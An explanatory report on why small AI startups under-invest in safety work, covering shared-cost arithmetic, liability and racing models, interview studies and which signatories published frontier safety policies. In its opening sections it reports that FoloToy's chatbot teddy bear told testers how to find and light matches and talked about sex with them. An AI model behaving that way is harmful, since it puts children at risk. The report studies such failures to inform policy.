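# Safety practices at small AI startups, and whether shared baseline standards lower their cost

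## Why safety work weighs more on a small AI company

The largest AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour, publish some of the results and keep plans for handling incidents. A small AI startup, a young company with few staff and little revenue that builds an AI product or model, can face many of the same hazards with far fewer people to look for them. Researchers call the spread of a practice from its first users to other firms "diffusion". Whether safety practices diffuse to small firms, and whether a common minimum standard with shared tools would help, depends a good deal on what the practices cost and who bears the harm when a firm goes without them.

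Some small companies are model developers, which train their own AI model. Others are application developers, which build a product on a model that someone else trained. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead distinguishes developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, and deployers, who put a system into a product or service. An application developer can be either or both of the last two.

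FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, is an application developer. Its teddy bear Kumma talked to children through a model trained by OpenAI, so FoloToy inherited whatever safeguards OpenAI had built into it. But FoloToy chose to put the model in a toy for children, and safeguards that suit adults may not be enough for them.

### The practices, and how they travel

A safety practice is a repeatable step that a company takes to find or reduce harm from an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists more than thirty. These are the main ones:

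- In threat modelling, staff map out how someone could misuse the system or how it could fail.
- A safety evaluation is a structured test of what the system can or will do that could cause harm.
- In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave.
- Monitoring means watching the system while people use it, and stepping in when it goes wrong.
- Access controls and acceptable use policies settle who may use the system and for what.
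- Incident response is the work of containing a harm once it has happened, and incident reporting is the work of recording it and telling others.
- A system card is a document in which a developer publishes how it tested a system and what risks it found.
- In an audit, insiders or outsiders check a system or a company against a standard.
- A frontier safety policy sets out a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, often in the form "if the model can do this, then we add that safeguard".

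The last of these hardly concerns a maker of teddy bears, but most of the others do. They also vary with funding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams with little access or few resources frequently miss bugs, so a clean result from a cheap exercise is weak evidence that a product is safe.

Safety practices can reach a small firm in several ways. An engineer who ran evaluations at a large laboratory may keep doing so at the next job. An investor can ask about testing before investing, and a corporate customer can require it in a contract. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a weakness in relying on customers. Buyers mostly cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is, any more than they can judge the software in an aircraft, so they cannot pay more for the safer one.

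Model suppliers can enforce their rules more bluntly, by cutting a customer off, but this works only while the customer has no other supplier to turn to. PIRG, an American consumer group, reported in November 2025 that FoloToy's bear Kumma had told its testers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped sales and begun a safety audit of all its products. Yet when the news agency AFP looked at the company's website, the bear was still on sale for $99, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

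Insurers can charge less to firms that take care, but they can also keep firms from learning from each other's accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns, citing cyber insurance as a precedent, that insurers and policyholders who fear lawsuits sometimes favor lawyers over safety engineers and conceal what they learn from an accident so that it cannot be used as evidence of negligence.

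The remaining route is law and standards. A baseline standard is a written minimum set of practices that every firm in a group is asked or required to meet. A compulsory standard also reaches companies that no customer, investor or supplier has pressed to adopt safety practices. Whatever the route, someone at the firm has to find time for the work. Startup staff find it harder to win support for it than staff at large companies do, according to research reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026).

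### What sharing does to the bill

Much safety work is a fixed cost, meaning that it costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. For example, a company with a hundred times the revenue of another does not need a hundred times as long to write a plan for handling incidents.

Let C be the cost of work that is common to all firms: a library of attack prompts, say, or a template for an incident plan. Let L be the cost of work specific to one firm's product, such as finding out what a particular bear tells a particular age group about matches. A firm on its own pays

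C + L.

Now suppose that n firms share the common part through shared tooling, meaning software, test sets or templates that someone makes once and many firms use. Each firm pays

C/n + L + a,

where a is the cost of adapting the shared material to its own product. Sharing is worth the trouble whenever C − C/n is larger than a.

This hypothetical example compares a company with $1 million in revenue to one with $100 million, using C = $150,000, L = $50,000 and a = $10,000.

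| Firms sharing (n) | Cost per firm | Share of $1 million revenue | Share of $100 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each works alone) | $200,000 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | $135,000 | 13.5% | 0.135% |
| 10 | $75,000 | 7.5% | 0.075% |
| 100 | $61,500 | 6.15% | about 0.06% |
| 1,000 | $60,150 | about 6% | about 0.06% |

With a hundred firms sharing, each saves $138,500. That is nearly 14% of the small company's revenue, perhaps an engineer's salary, but a negligible share of the large company's revenue.

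When ten firms share the common work, each saves about nine-tenths of what it would save if a hundred shared it. No number of firms can reduce the cost per firm below L + a, which is $60,000 here. The case for shared tooling therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is common. If the two figures were swapped, with $50,000 of common work and $150,000 of specific work, sharing among a hundred firms would lower each firm's cost only to $160,500, a saving of about a fifth.

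The formula also assumes that someone will build the shared material before the hundred firms have agreed to pay for it. It sets the same cost for both companies, although a company with $100 million in revenue probably has more products to test. And it treats the shared version as equal in quality to a custom one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. Similarly, if a shared test set misses a failure, every firm that relies on it could miss the same failure.

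### Why a firm may skip work it can afford

Even if the bill falls to $61,500, an informed, well-meaning company may still decline to pay it, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the classic paper on "judgment proof" parties, which cannot pay in full the damages for which a court finds them liable. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets, for whom a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000 because either would take everything. The threat of being sued therefore deters such a person less than it should.

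The same logic applies to the invented example, in which a startup with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but the firm's own expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. Even if the safety work removed the risk completely, the firm would spend $61,500 to save itself $20,000. The other $480,000 of the benefit would go to the people it might have harmed, and a firm that considers only its own finances has no reason to count that.

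In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care x, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. The best level for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm from an accident. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but whose assets y are less than H, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and below some level of assets it takes none.

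At a 1% risk, a firm has reason to pay $200,000 for complete protection only if it has more than $20 million to lose. If shared tooling lowers the price to $61,500, the threshold falls to $6.15 million. Sharing therefore gives firms with between $6.15 million and $20 million to lose a reason to pay, but not firms with less at stake, which include many of the startups the tools are meant for.

The calculation assumes that a startup can lose only the money it has in the bank, which is questionable. A startup with $2 million in the bank may be worth $20 million to its founders and investors, and a ruinous judgment would wipe that out too. Based on the $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000, well above the cost of the safety work. The argument is therefore strongest for companies with poor prospects as well as little money. Founders may also not want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues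 leave this motive out of much of their analysis, though they say they don't think companies are driven by profit alone.

However, liability is often a weaker threat than the calculation assumes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that providers of AI legal services frequently limit their liability in their terms of service. It calls the field a classic case of the judgment-proof problem because so many providers are early-stage companies with limited funds. Victims may also struggle to show who was at fault when a model developer, an application builder and a deployer all contributed to the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites empirical studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. Large companies face it too, but only in a very large catastrophe.

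A small firm's incentive to do safety work depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, and Shavell finds that this gives it a stronger incentive to take care. If the $61,500 of work only halved the risk, a firm would need about $12 million in assets before the work paid for itself under strict liability, but still only $6.15 million under negligence. This may support a written baseline, which could tell courts and firms what due care is, but Shavell assumes for convenience that care costs effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to his article, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Safety work at a startup costs mostly money, so it is unclear which rule would lead to more of it.

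Shavell discusses several remedies that could close the gap, each with a drawback for small firms. Governments could make liability insurance compulsory. Startups would be unlikely to buy it voluntarily, because a fair premium against the $50 million accident is $500,000, and 96% of that would cover losses the startup would never bear itself. If the insurer can see whether the firm does its safety work and cuts the premium accordingly, the firm will spend $61,500 on that work to avoid the $500,000. If the insurer can't see this, insurance makes the firm more careless, since even its own assets are no longer at stake. A company with $1 million in revenue may also be unable to find $500,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, acknowledges that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of an activity altogether, including some that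 ought to be in it.

Courts or legislators could instead extend liability to a wealthier party with some control over the risk. For an application developer, that would most obviously be the company that supplies its model. The remaining option for small AI firms is direct regulation, which requires a firm to take certain steps before it may operate. A compulsory baseline standard is one example. Its main advantage here is that it doesn't depend on the firm's assets. However, it is only as good as the regulator's choice of steps, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the harm it continues to risk.

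### Rivals, and common rules

A firm also has to consider what its competitors are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of this worry, models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

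Two more quantities drive the result. One is μ, the width of the range from which the teams' capabilities come; when it is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The other is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, a team that trims its safety by a sliver gains a slightly better chance of winning, worth se/μ per unit trimmed. It also runs a slightly greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 1/n. The two balance at

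s = μ/(en),

or at full safety when that figure is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halve the enmity and the two-team race becomes perfectly safe, while the five-team race still ends in disaster 60% of the time.

The race model's scoring rule applies to startups selling chatbots. Time spent on testing is time not spent on getting ahead, and a founder who expects competitors to skip the tests has a reason to skip them too. The rest of the model does not fit these startups. It assumes one prize and a disaster that is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, whereas several startups can share a market and a faulty product mostly hurts other people. Even within the model, more rivals do not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough,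 extra teams lower it.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, accept that competition can produce such a race to the bottom but treat it as a problem that companies can solve. They argue that being first isn't always an advantage, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When it is, they describe a collective action problem in which every firm would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to do better by cutting corners. A firm cooperates when it trusts the others enough and the incentives make cooperation worth the risk, and both trust and incentives can change.

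In another invented example, two startups each choose whether to test their product. If both test, each earns 5; if neither does, each earns 3. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival earns 6. Skipping pays better whatever the other firm does, so neither tests and each earns 3 instead of 5. If shared tooling makes testing cheaper by 1.5, testing becomes the better choice for a firm that thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. A rule that penalizes any firm 3 for skipping does more, even without the tools, because it makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

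Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which like AI companies gain from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have together raised minimum standards. Their proposals for AI include joint work on test sets and benchmarks, stronger rewards for meeting safety standards and stronger penalties for breaching them. They are cautious about voluntary schemes, noting that the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose sanctions.

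Common rules can reduce safety, though, if they apply to the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one producer of a general-purpose model and several specialists who adapt it. In its worked example with three specialists, a weak safety floor for the specialists alone left two of the three domains less safe than no regulation. Regulating both the producer and the specialists avoided this. The result is theoretical, but it counts against any plan that sets a light baseline for application developers and none for their suppliers.

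### Adoption, substantive compliance and harm

We can infer from arguments of this kind which way costs and incentives push firms, but we need evidence to know how far firms move. There are three separate questions to test. The first is adoption, or whether a firm says or shows that it has taken up a practice. The second is substantive compliance, or whether the firm carries out the practice as intended and not only on paper. The third is harm, or whether fewer people get hurt or people get hurt less badly.

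FoloToy shows how much adoption, substantive compliance and reduced harm can differ. The company restored sales after its review and said that new safeguards and better filters were in place, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. That counts as adoption, but to establish substantive compliance, someone outside the company would have to ask the new bear the same questions that PIRG asked the old one. Even a good result would not show that children had come to less harm, which depends on what they ask a toy and what they do with the answers.

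The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence that risk management practices work in real use remains limited, partly because companies report so few incidents. It lists small and medium-sized firms among those for whom more research is needed. The effect of a baseline standard on small firms is also hard to measure statistically. If a hundred startups each run a 1% risk of a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is one. A standard that halved the risk would lower the expected number to one half, a difference too small to detect by counting accidents at a hundred firms.

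## What studies of AI startups found

Most research on how companies handle AI risks relies on asking the people who build it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Wesley Deng and eight colleagues reviewed 161 studies from between 2019 and August 2025, about two-thirds of which used interviews. The studies concern "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and explainability (whether anyone can tell why a model gave its answer) as well as safety. They most often examine fairness testing, explainability and documentation, so they are better evidence of how responsible practices spread than of how many firms test their models for dangerous behaviour.

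Those habits have spread across the industry. Deng and colleagues report that in the earlier studies, developers often found biases by accident or reacted only after outsiders complained. From 2023 onwards, more of them had standing test procedures, specialist colleagues and toolkits already in daily use. Most comparisons over time involve different groups of people, so some of the apparent change may come from differences in who agreed to take part. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too described a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

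The finding that startup staff get less support for this work than staff at large companies comes from six of the 161 studies. In one of them, Keeley Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people at small businesses and startups thought it important to check models for bias and explain their outputs. But the struggle to survive and the pace of development left them little room to do either, whereas large technology companies had dedicated teams.

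All six studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how startups that build chatbots or agents behave now. At least three of the six gathered evidence only or mainly from startups and other smaller organisations, so comparing their findings with large companies depends on other researchers' studies. The wider literature also draws heavily on participants from a few countries. Deng and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the share of papers with American participants, 130 of 161 and 38.42%. The United States leads by either figure, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

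### Tools that small firms wanted but could not afford

The older studies are still useful because they describe in detail how a lack of money leads to too little testing. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people about how their organisations chose data, evaluated models and thought about bias. Twelve worked at startups, and the others came from two listed companies, a small property firm, a city government and a venture capital fund. The poorest organisations had fewer than 15 employees.

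Nearly every organisation worried about releasing a biased model, and one interviewee called this the "biggest business concern" for companies that use machine learning. Nobody reported an effective way to test for fairness. Most checked their models by hand against examples they had picked, and no two companies had the same process.

One pet-care startup retrained its model each time it collected more videos of dogs, and performance sometimes fell for no obvious reason. A large company can train the same model several times and keep the best version, but the startup could not afford to. It therefore held off adding more varied data until its users clearly needed it. That kept the product stable during its trial phase, but Hopkins and Booth point out that the same caution in a finished product can prolong a bias. The startup needed old versions of its models and data to trace faults, and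 it could store them only because it had won free credit from Google's cloud service.

Several companies also wanted tools that explain a model's output, but decided the tools cost too much for something so experimental. Companies that did use them got limited value. One startup, a machine learning consultancy, used Shapley values, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. It had to design a new interface for each type of data, and its customers did not know how to read the results. A listed company with far more money also found that similar methods did not help its users.

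The software for such methods is free, but these firms had to spend money fitting it to their products and explaining the results to their customers. In the cost formula given earlier, the software had already reduced the common cost C, but the firms still had to pay the specific cost L and the adaptation cost a.

Other firms relied on their users to catch mistakes. A startup that made diagnostic software for healthcare argued that errors were "low risk" because a clinician made the final decision. It said that, at worst, a patient would have a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth find this reasoning troubling, and cite research in which people deferred to a model's prediction even though they would have done better alone.

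The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Hopkins and Booth recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and several companies declined to take part, saying they did not do machine learning even where their marketing said otherwise. Firms that advertise AI but decline to discuss it may well test less than those that took part.

### What investors, customers and regulators reward

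A startup also depends on outsiders who may not value careful testing. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 founders and staff at 20 early-stage American startups. They counted a company as early-stage if it had raised less than $50 million or had not gone past its Series B, usually the second large round of investment. The most common fields were healthcare, business analytics and fitness.

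Many interviewees cared about scientific rigour and described careful work on data and evaluation. Investors and clients often could not judge that work or had no interest in it. When two founders presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed them as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another interviewee said that any accuracy figure shown to outsiders had to be 90% or above. If it fell short, the company could raise it without improving the model by changing the measure, for example by counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses instead of its top three.

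Careful work could even make a product look worse. One company trained its model on varied data so that it would work for more kinds of people, but its accuracy then looked worse than that of competitors who used a single, uniform dataset. Askell and colleagues worried about buyers who cannot judge safety. Here, buyers could compare accuracy figures, but the less careful firms had the better ones.

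Founders sometimes resisted this pressure. Some avoided venture capital because they expected investors to push for publicity and fast growth, and several raised money from the public instead. One company sought investors willing to lose sales over its values, and had refused requests from clients. But Winecoff and Watkins note that founders who can choose their investors probably have advantages already. An interviewee who had turned down money called being able to do so a luxury.

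The two interview studies differ on regulation, another source of pressure. Most of the founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed approved of privacy law, and some had adopted protections before any law required them to. Hopkins and Booth found that the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and similar rules had barely changed most of their interviewees' work. None of these interviewees was directly concerned about having to explain automated decisions, although legal scholars were then debating whether the GDPR gives people a right to such explanations.

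These results are compatible, since a founder can easily approve of a law that requires little change. The clearest exception among Hopkins and Booth's interviewees worked at a well-resourced listed company, which had spent more than six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR and came to understand its own data much better in the process. One company is weak evidence, but the case suggests that a legal requirement can improve practice when a firm has the staff to carry it out properly.

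Founders in healthcare were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear many medical products before Americans can buy them. They complained of high costs and a review process that varied from case to case. One startup decided to drop AI products that the interviewee believed could save lives, partly because approval was difficult. Another interviewee thought the FDA asked for relatively little evidence, and that the expense came from getting through the process.

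Winecoff and Watkins suggest two reasons why founders accepted privacy law but not FDA review. One is that privacy fits the values of people who work in technology, and people follow a rule more easily when they already agree with it. The other is that privacy rules apply in much the same way to everyone, whereas FDA review takes expertise and money to negotiate. The second reason is encouraging for a baseline standard, because following a fixed list of steps is cheaper than negotiating with an official whose requirements are hard to predict. The study cannot settle which reason matters more. Winecoff and Watkins describe it as exploratory and say its small sample does not represent AI startups in general.

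### What startups with AI principles did

For *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI startups and found that 58% had AI principles, which state the values a company's AI work should follow. Principles were more common among startups that shared data with high-technology firms and among those with experience of privacy regulation.

Startups in these two groups were also more likely to have dropped training data or turned down business because of their principles. Startups with principles were more likely than those without to train staff in unconscious bias, hire women and people from ethnic minorities as programmers, seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data.

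Having principles is only a weak form of adoption, because a statement of values is not a repeatable step for finding or reducing harm. The costly actions are better evidence that some firms meant what they wrote, since a startup short of money has little reason to refuse a customer for show. But even these actions are little evidence of testing, because a company can drop a questionable dataset, hire a more varied team and still release a product without trying to make it misbehave.

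The figure of 58% may also be too high, because startups that have thought about ethics are probably more willing to answer questions about it. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports a survey of AI startups in which 59% of respondents had principles. Impink and his colleagues contacted 4,593 firms, mainly in Europe and the United States, and 376 (8%) responded.

Suppose that startups with principles were twice as likely to respond as startups without them. If p is the true share with principles, the share among respondents is

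2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p).

Setting this equal to 0.59 gives p = 0.42. A modest difference in willingness to respond would therefore make a minority of startups look like a majority in the survey. The factor of two is hypothetical, and the bias could be smaller or run the other way, but because 92% of firms did not respond, the survey data cannot rule out a bias of this size.

The links with data sharing and privacy law also have several possible explanations. A large technology company might require its partners to adopt principles, spreading them from large firms to small ones, or it might choose partners that already look responsible. Similarly, founders who care about privacy might be drawn to businesses that privacy law covers.

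Funding could also explain part of the pattern. The working-paper version, *Ethical AI development*, lists funding beyond the seed round (a startup's first outside investment) alongside data sharing and privacy regulation. An invented example shows how funding alone could make principles look effective. Suppose 80 of 100 well-funded startups have principles, compared with 30 of 100 poorly funded ones. Suppose also that 60% of the well-funded startups and 10% of the poorly funded ones seek expert advice, whether or not they have principles.

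| | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded firms | 80, of which 48 seek advice | 20, of which 12 seek advice |
| Poorly funded firms | 30, of which 3 seek advice | 70, of which 7 seek advice |
| All firms | 51 of 110 seek advice (46%) | 19 of 90 seek advice (21%) |

In this example, firms with principles are more than twice as likely to seek advice, even though the principles have no effect. A researcher who knows each firm's funding can correct for it by comparing firms with similar funding, but it is harder to correct for a founder's conscience.

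Investors may still find principles useful for predicting which startups seek expert advice, even if the principles aren't the cause. Policymakers need to know whether principles affect conduct, because requiring every startup to adopt them will change conduct only if they do. To test this fairly, researchers could offer a ready-made set of principles to randomly chosen startups and compare their conduct a year later with that of startups that received no offer. Such tests are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies.

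### Work that one person can do

Principles and support from company leaders probably matter more for some practices than for others. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who set a software team's priorities and work between its engineers and the company's leaders. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, just over half of them American. Participants had to use generative AI in their own work or be building it into products, so this study is closer to today's startups than the earlier ones.

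Smith and colleagues divide product managers' actions into two groups. Managers can take the first kind with few resources and no encouragement from the company, such as reviewing work alone or with the team and setting standards for protecting private data. The second kind, which includes audits, tests for bias, red teaming and delaying a product's release, requires money, staff and other people's agreement.

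Smith and colleagues found that commitment from leaders and organisation-level principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. They used logistic regression, which usually gives results as odds ratios, and an odds ratio can look much larger than the difference in practice. For example, if 10% of managers without committed leaders run audits, the odds are 1 to 9. If the published figure is an odds ratio, the odds with committed leaders would be 14 to 9, or about 61% of managers, which would make audits about six times as common rather than fourteen.

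Even a sixfold difference would be large, but the survey shares a weakness with the one by Bessen and colleagues, in that the same person describes both the company's attitude and their own conduct. Someone who runs audits will have noticed whether the company supports them, while someone who has never tried to run one may not know.

The division suggests that practices requiring only one person will spread most easily. A manager who regularly reviews a chatbot's answers with the team can keep doing so at the next job without asking for a budget. Red teaming and audits spread less easily because the new employer has to pay for them again. But they are designed to uncover what a team has overlooked, so a startup could adopt several good habits from larger companies and still fail to discover that its toy explains how to light matches.

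Lack of resources is probably also a different problem in a startup. Smith and colleagues sent their call for interviews through a large technology company to its employees and partners. At a company that large, the main obstacle to a red-teaming exercise may be getting approval. Hopkins and Booth found that individuals at smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions, but fewer resources and less developed processes for assessing bias. A founder can approve red teaming quickly and then find that nobody has time to do it. Stronger commitment from leaders, which Smith and colleagues recommend, would not solve that problem.

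How a small firm makes decisions can also matter. Smith and colleagues describe a 2022 study of German AI startups by Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski. Ethical practices took hold when staff treated them as both a personal and a shared responsibility, and drew on the group decision-making traditional in German companies. Sloane and Zakrzewski caution against assuming the same structures exist elsewhere.

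### Which barriers a shared baseline could lower

The obstacles these studies describe are a lack of money, time, expertise, clear guidance and customer demand. A shared baseline would affect each one differently, and firms would still have to deal with part of every obstacle themselves.

| Barrier | What a shared baseline could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spread the cost of common tests and templates | Computing, staff and adaptation to the product |
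| Time | Save preparation, and slow rivals equally if it is compulsory | The hours spent testing and fixing |
| Expertise | Supply default tests with instructions | Judging what a result means |
| Unclear guidance | Set out which steps are enough | Risks peculiar to one product |
| Customer demand | Give buyers a mark to ask for | Persuading buyers to ask for it |

Unclear guidance is the barrier that a baseline addresses most directly. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021) observe in *Ethics and AI Startups* that startups had little direction from regulators or past court cases and had to weigh ethical concerns against access to data on their own. A written minimum standard would at least spare each founder from inventing a test plan.

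The guidelines that large companies publish have not filled this gap. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. It found that companies struggled to apply major technology firms' guidelines, largely because these didn't match particular stages of building a product. More than 100 of the 161 studies in the review contain some version of the complaint that tools and policies are too abstract.

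A useful baseline for startups would therefore have to be specific. For a children's chatbot, it might specify which topics to test, how many times and before which release. But each added detail reduces the number of firms that can use the same document. A baseline for all AI startups could split its cost among thousands of firms but help each only a little, while one for talking toys might help a great deal but have only a few dozen users. That may be enough users, since most of the saving in the earlier cost example came from the first ten firms.

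Expertise is harder to put into a document. More than 120 of the studies in the review found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the knowledge or training to do it well, so large companies have the problem too. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethical principles, government initiatives and ways of reducing risk varied by role and region. Anyone writing an international baseline could not assume that readers know the basics.

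Giving people tools they do not understand can backfire. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant or whether they suited the model. They then used the results to argue that the model was fair. The toolkit made it easier to adopt a practice without complying in substance. Deng and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what each measure captures, when it applies and what to do about a bad result. That would help with routine cases, but someone at the firm would still have to recognise an unusual one.

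Shared material can save companies money and time, but they must still run the tests themselves. The pet-care startup needed more computing power, which a template would not have provided, but a grant of cloud credit helped. A baseline would also ease the fear of losing ground to rivals, but only if regulators enforced it, because it would then delay every firm. Whether a very small company can afford the remaining work depends on current prices.

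A baseline may have its most unexpected effect on the barrier of customer demand. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that customers responded much better to FDA approval than to performance statistics. The founder's company had struggled to explain its careful methods to outsiders, but buyers understood a regulator's approval. A well-known baseline standard could similarly help a startup with a good chatbot and no reputation gain buyers' trust. Deng and colleagues also report that teams put more effort into explainability once customers visibly wanted it, so a mark that buyers learn to ask for could build support inside the firm for the work the mark requires.

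A simple passing score encourages firms to aim for the score itself. Winecoff and Watkins point to the "80% rule", an American legal rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, it is a warning sign if an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. AI researchers have often used this threshold as a test of fairness while ignoring its legal context. Startups already adjust accuracy figures to reach 90%, and a baseline that required only a score would encourage them to adjust that too. Asking firms to publish their test questions and failures would make this harder, as would an outside check, but both would add to a small firm's costs.

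Another obstacle is that application developers often cannot see how their supplier built the underlying model, and the supplier may not see how people use the finished product. Deng and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more companies build on other firms' generative models. If a baseline applied only to application developers, they would have to assess risks without the information they need, so the baseline would also have to require suppliers to disclose how they tested their models and where those models fail.

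## What smaller AI developers publish, and when safeguards arrive

Interviews and surveys depend on what people are willing to say about their own employers. Published documents are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company promised a safety policy and then posted one. But a company can test thoroughly without publishing anything, or fail to follow a good policy it has posted.

### Who kept the promise made at Seoul

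In May 2024, sixteen organisations agreed at a summit in Seoul to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a voluntary promise to publish a frontier safety policy. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the organisations. They include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as much smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

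The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model crossed one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the strongest promise, which is to stop developing or deploying a model if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the policies were due before the February 2025 Paris AI summit.

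In March 2025, METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more organisations had signed by then, making twenty signatories. METR still gave the count as twelve in June 2026. It may not have updated the page, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also lists twelve publishers, and it mentions events as late as February 2026.

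Eight signatories are therefore missing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for its on-device AI, but counts neither document as a policy for severe risks. The other six are smaller developers.

The table covers the ten smaller signatories. The dates come from the *Grading Rubric* and the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The scores, from Stelling and colleagues, measure how much each policy commits its company to do.

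| Signatory | Country | Policy published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | United States | July 2024 | 11% |
| Naver | South Korea | 2024 | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | 8% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 2025 | 24% |
| Inflection AI | United States | None | – |
| Mistral AI | France | None | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI | China | None | – |

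Four of these ten published a policy, compared with eight of the ten larger signatories. With so few organisations, this is weak evidence that size matters. If size made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in six. Nationality may explain part of the gap, since none of the three Chinese signatories published a policy. Without them, four of the seven remaining smaller signatories did.

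"Smaller" is also a relative term here. Naver is one of South Korea's largest internet companies, and G42 is a large technology group. The closest thing in the table to a small AI startup is Magic, which makes AI for programmers. When the *Grading Rubric* came out in September 2024, it counted only four published policies, including Magic's. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not yet published theirs. Magic's example shows that a young company can write a frontier safety policy.

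### What the policies commit a company to do

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. A policy scores zero on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "may consider".

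No company scored well. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. The eight larger companies averaged 22% and the four smaller ones 13%. Magic, Naver and Cohere had the three lowest scores.

G42 is the exception among the smaller signatories, with a higher score than Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon. Without G42, the smaller companies' average falls to about 10%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, helped write G42's policy. SaferAI's help may have produced a better policy, or SaferAI may have known what would score well.

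A low score can also reflect a deliberate choice. Cohere's policy leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously because the company considers research into these dangers immature. A company whose models trail the best may be sensible to put its limited effort elsewhere, but leaving out these risks becomes harder to justify as its models improve.

The scores also depend heavily on what the graders look for. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. On AI Lab Watch, a website whose scores also cover research and published test results, Google DeepMind received 20% and Meta 5%.

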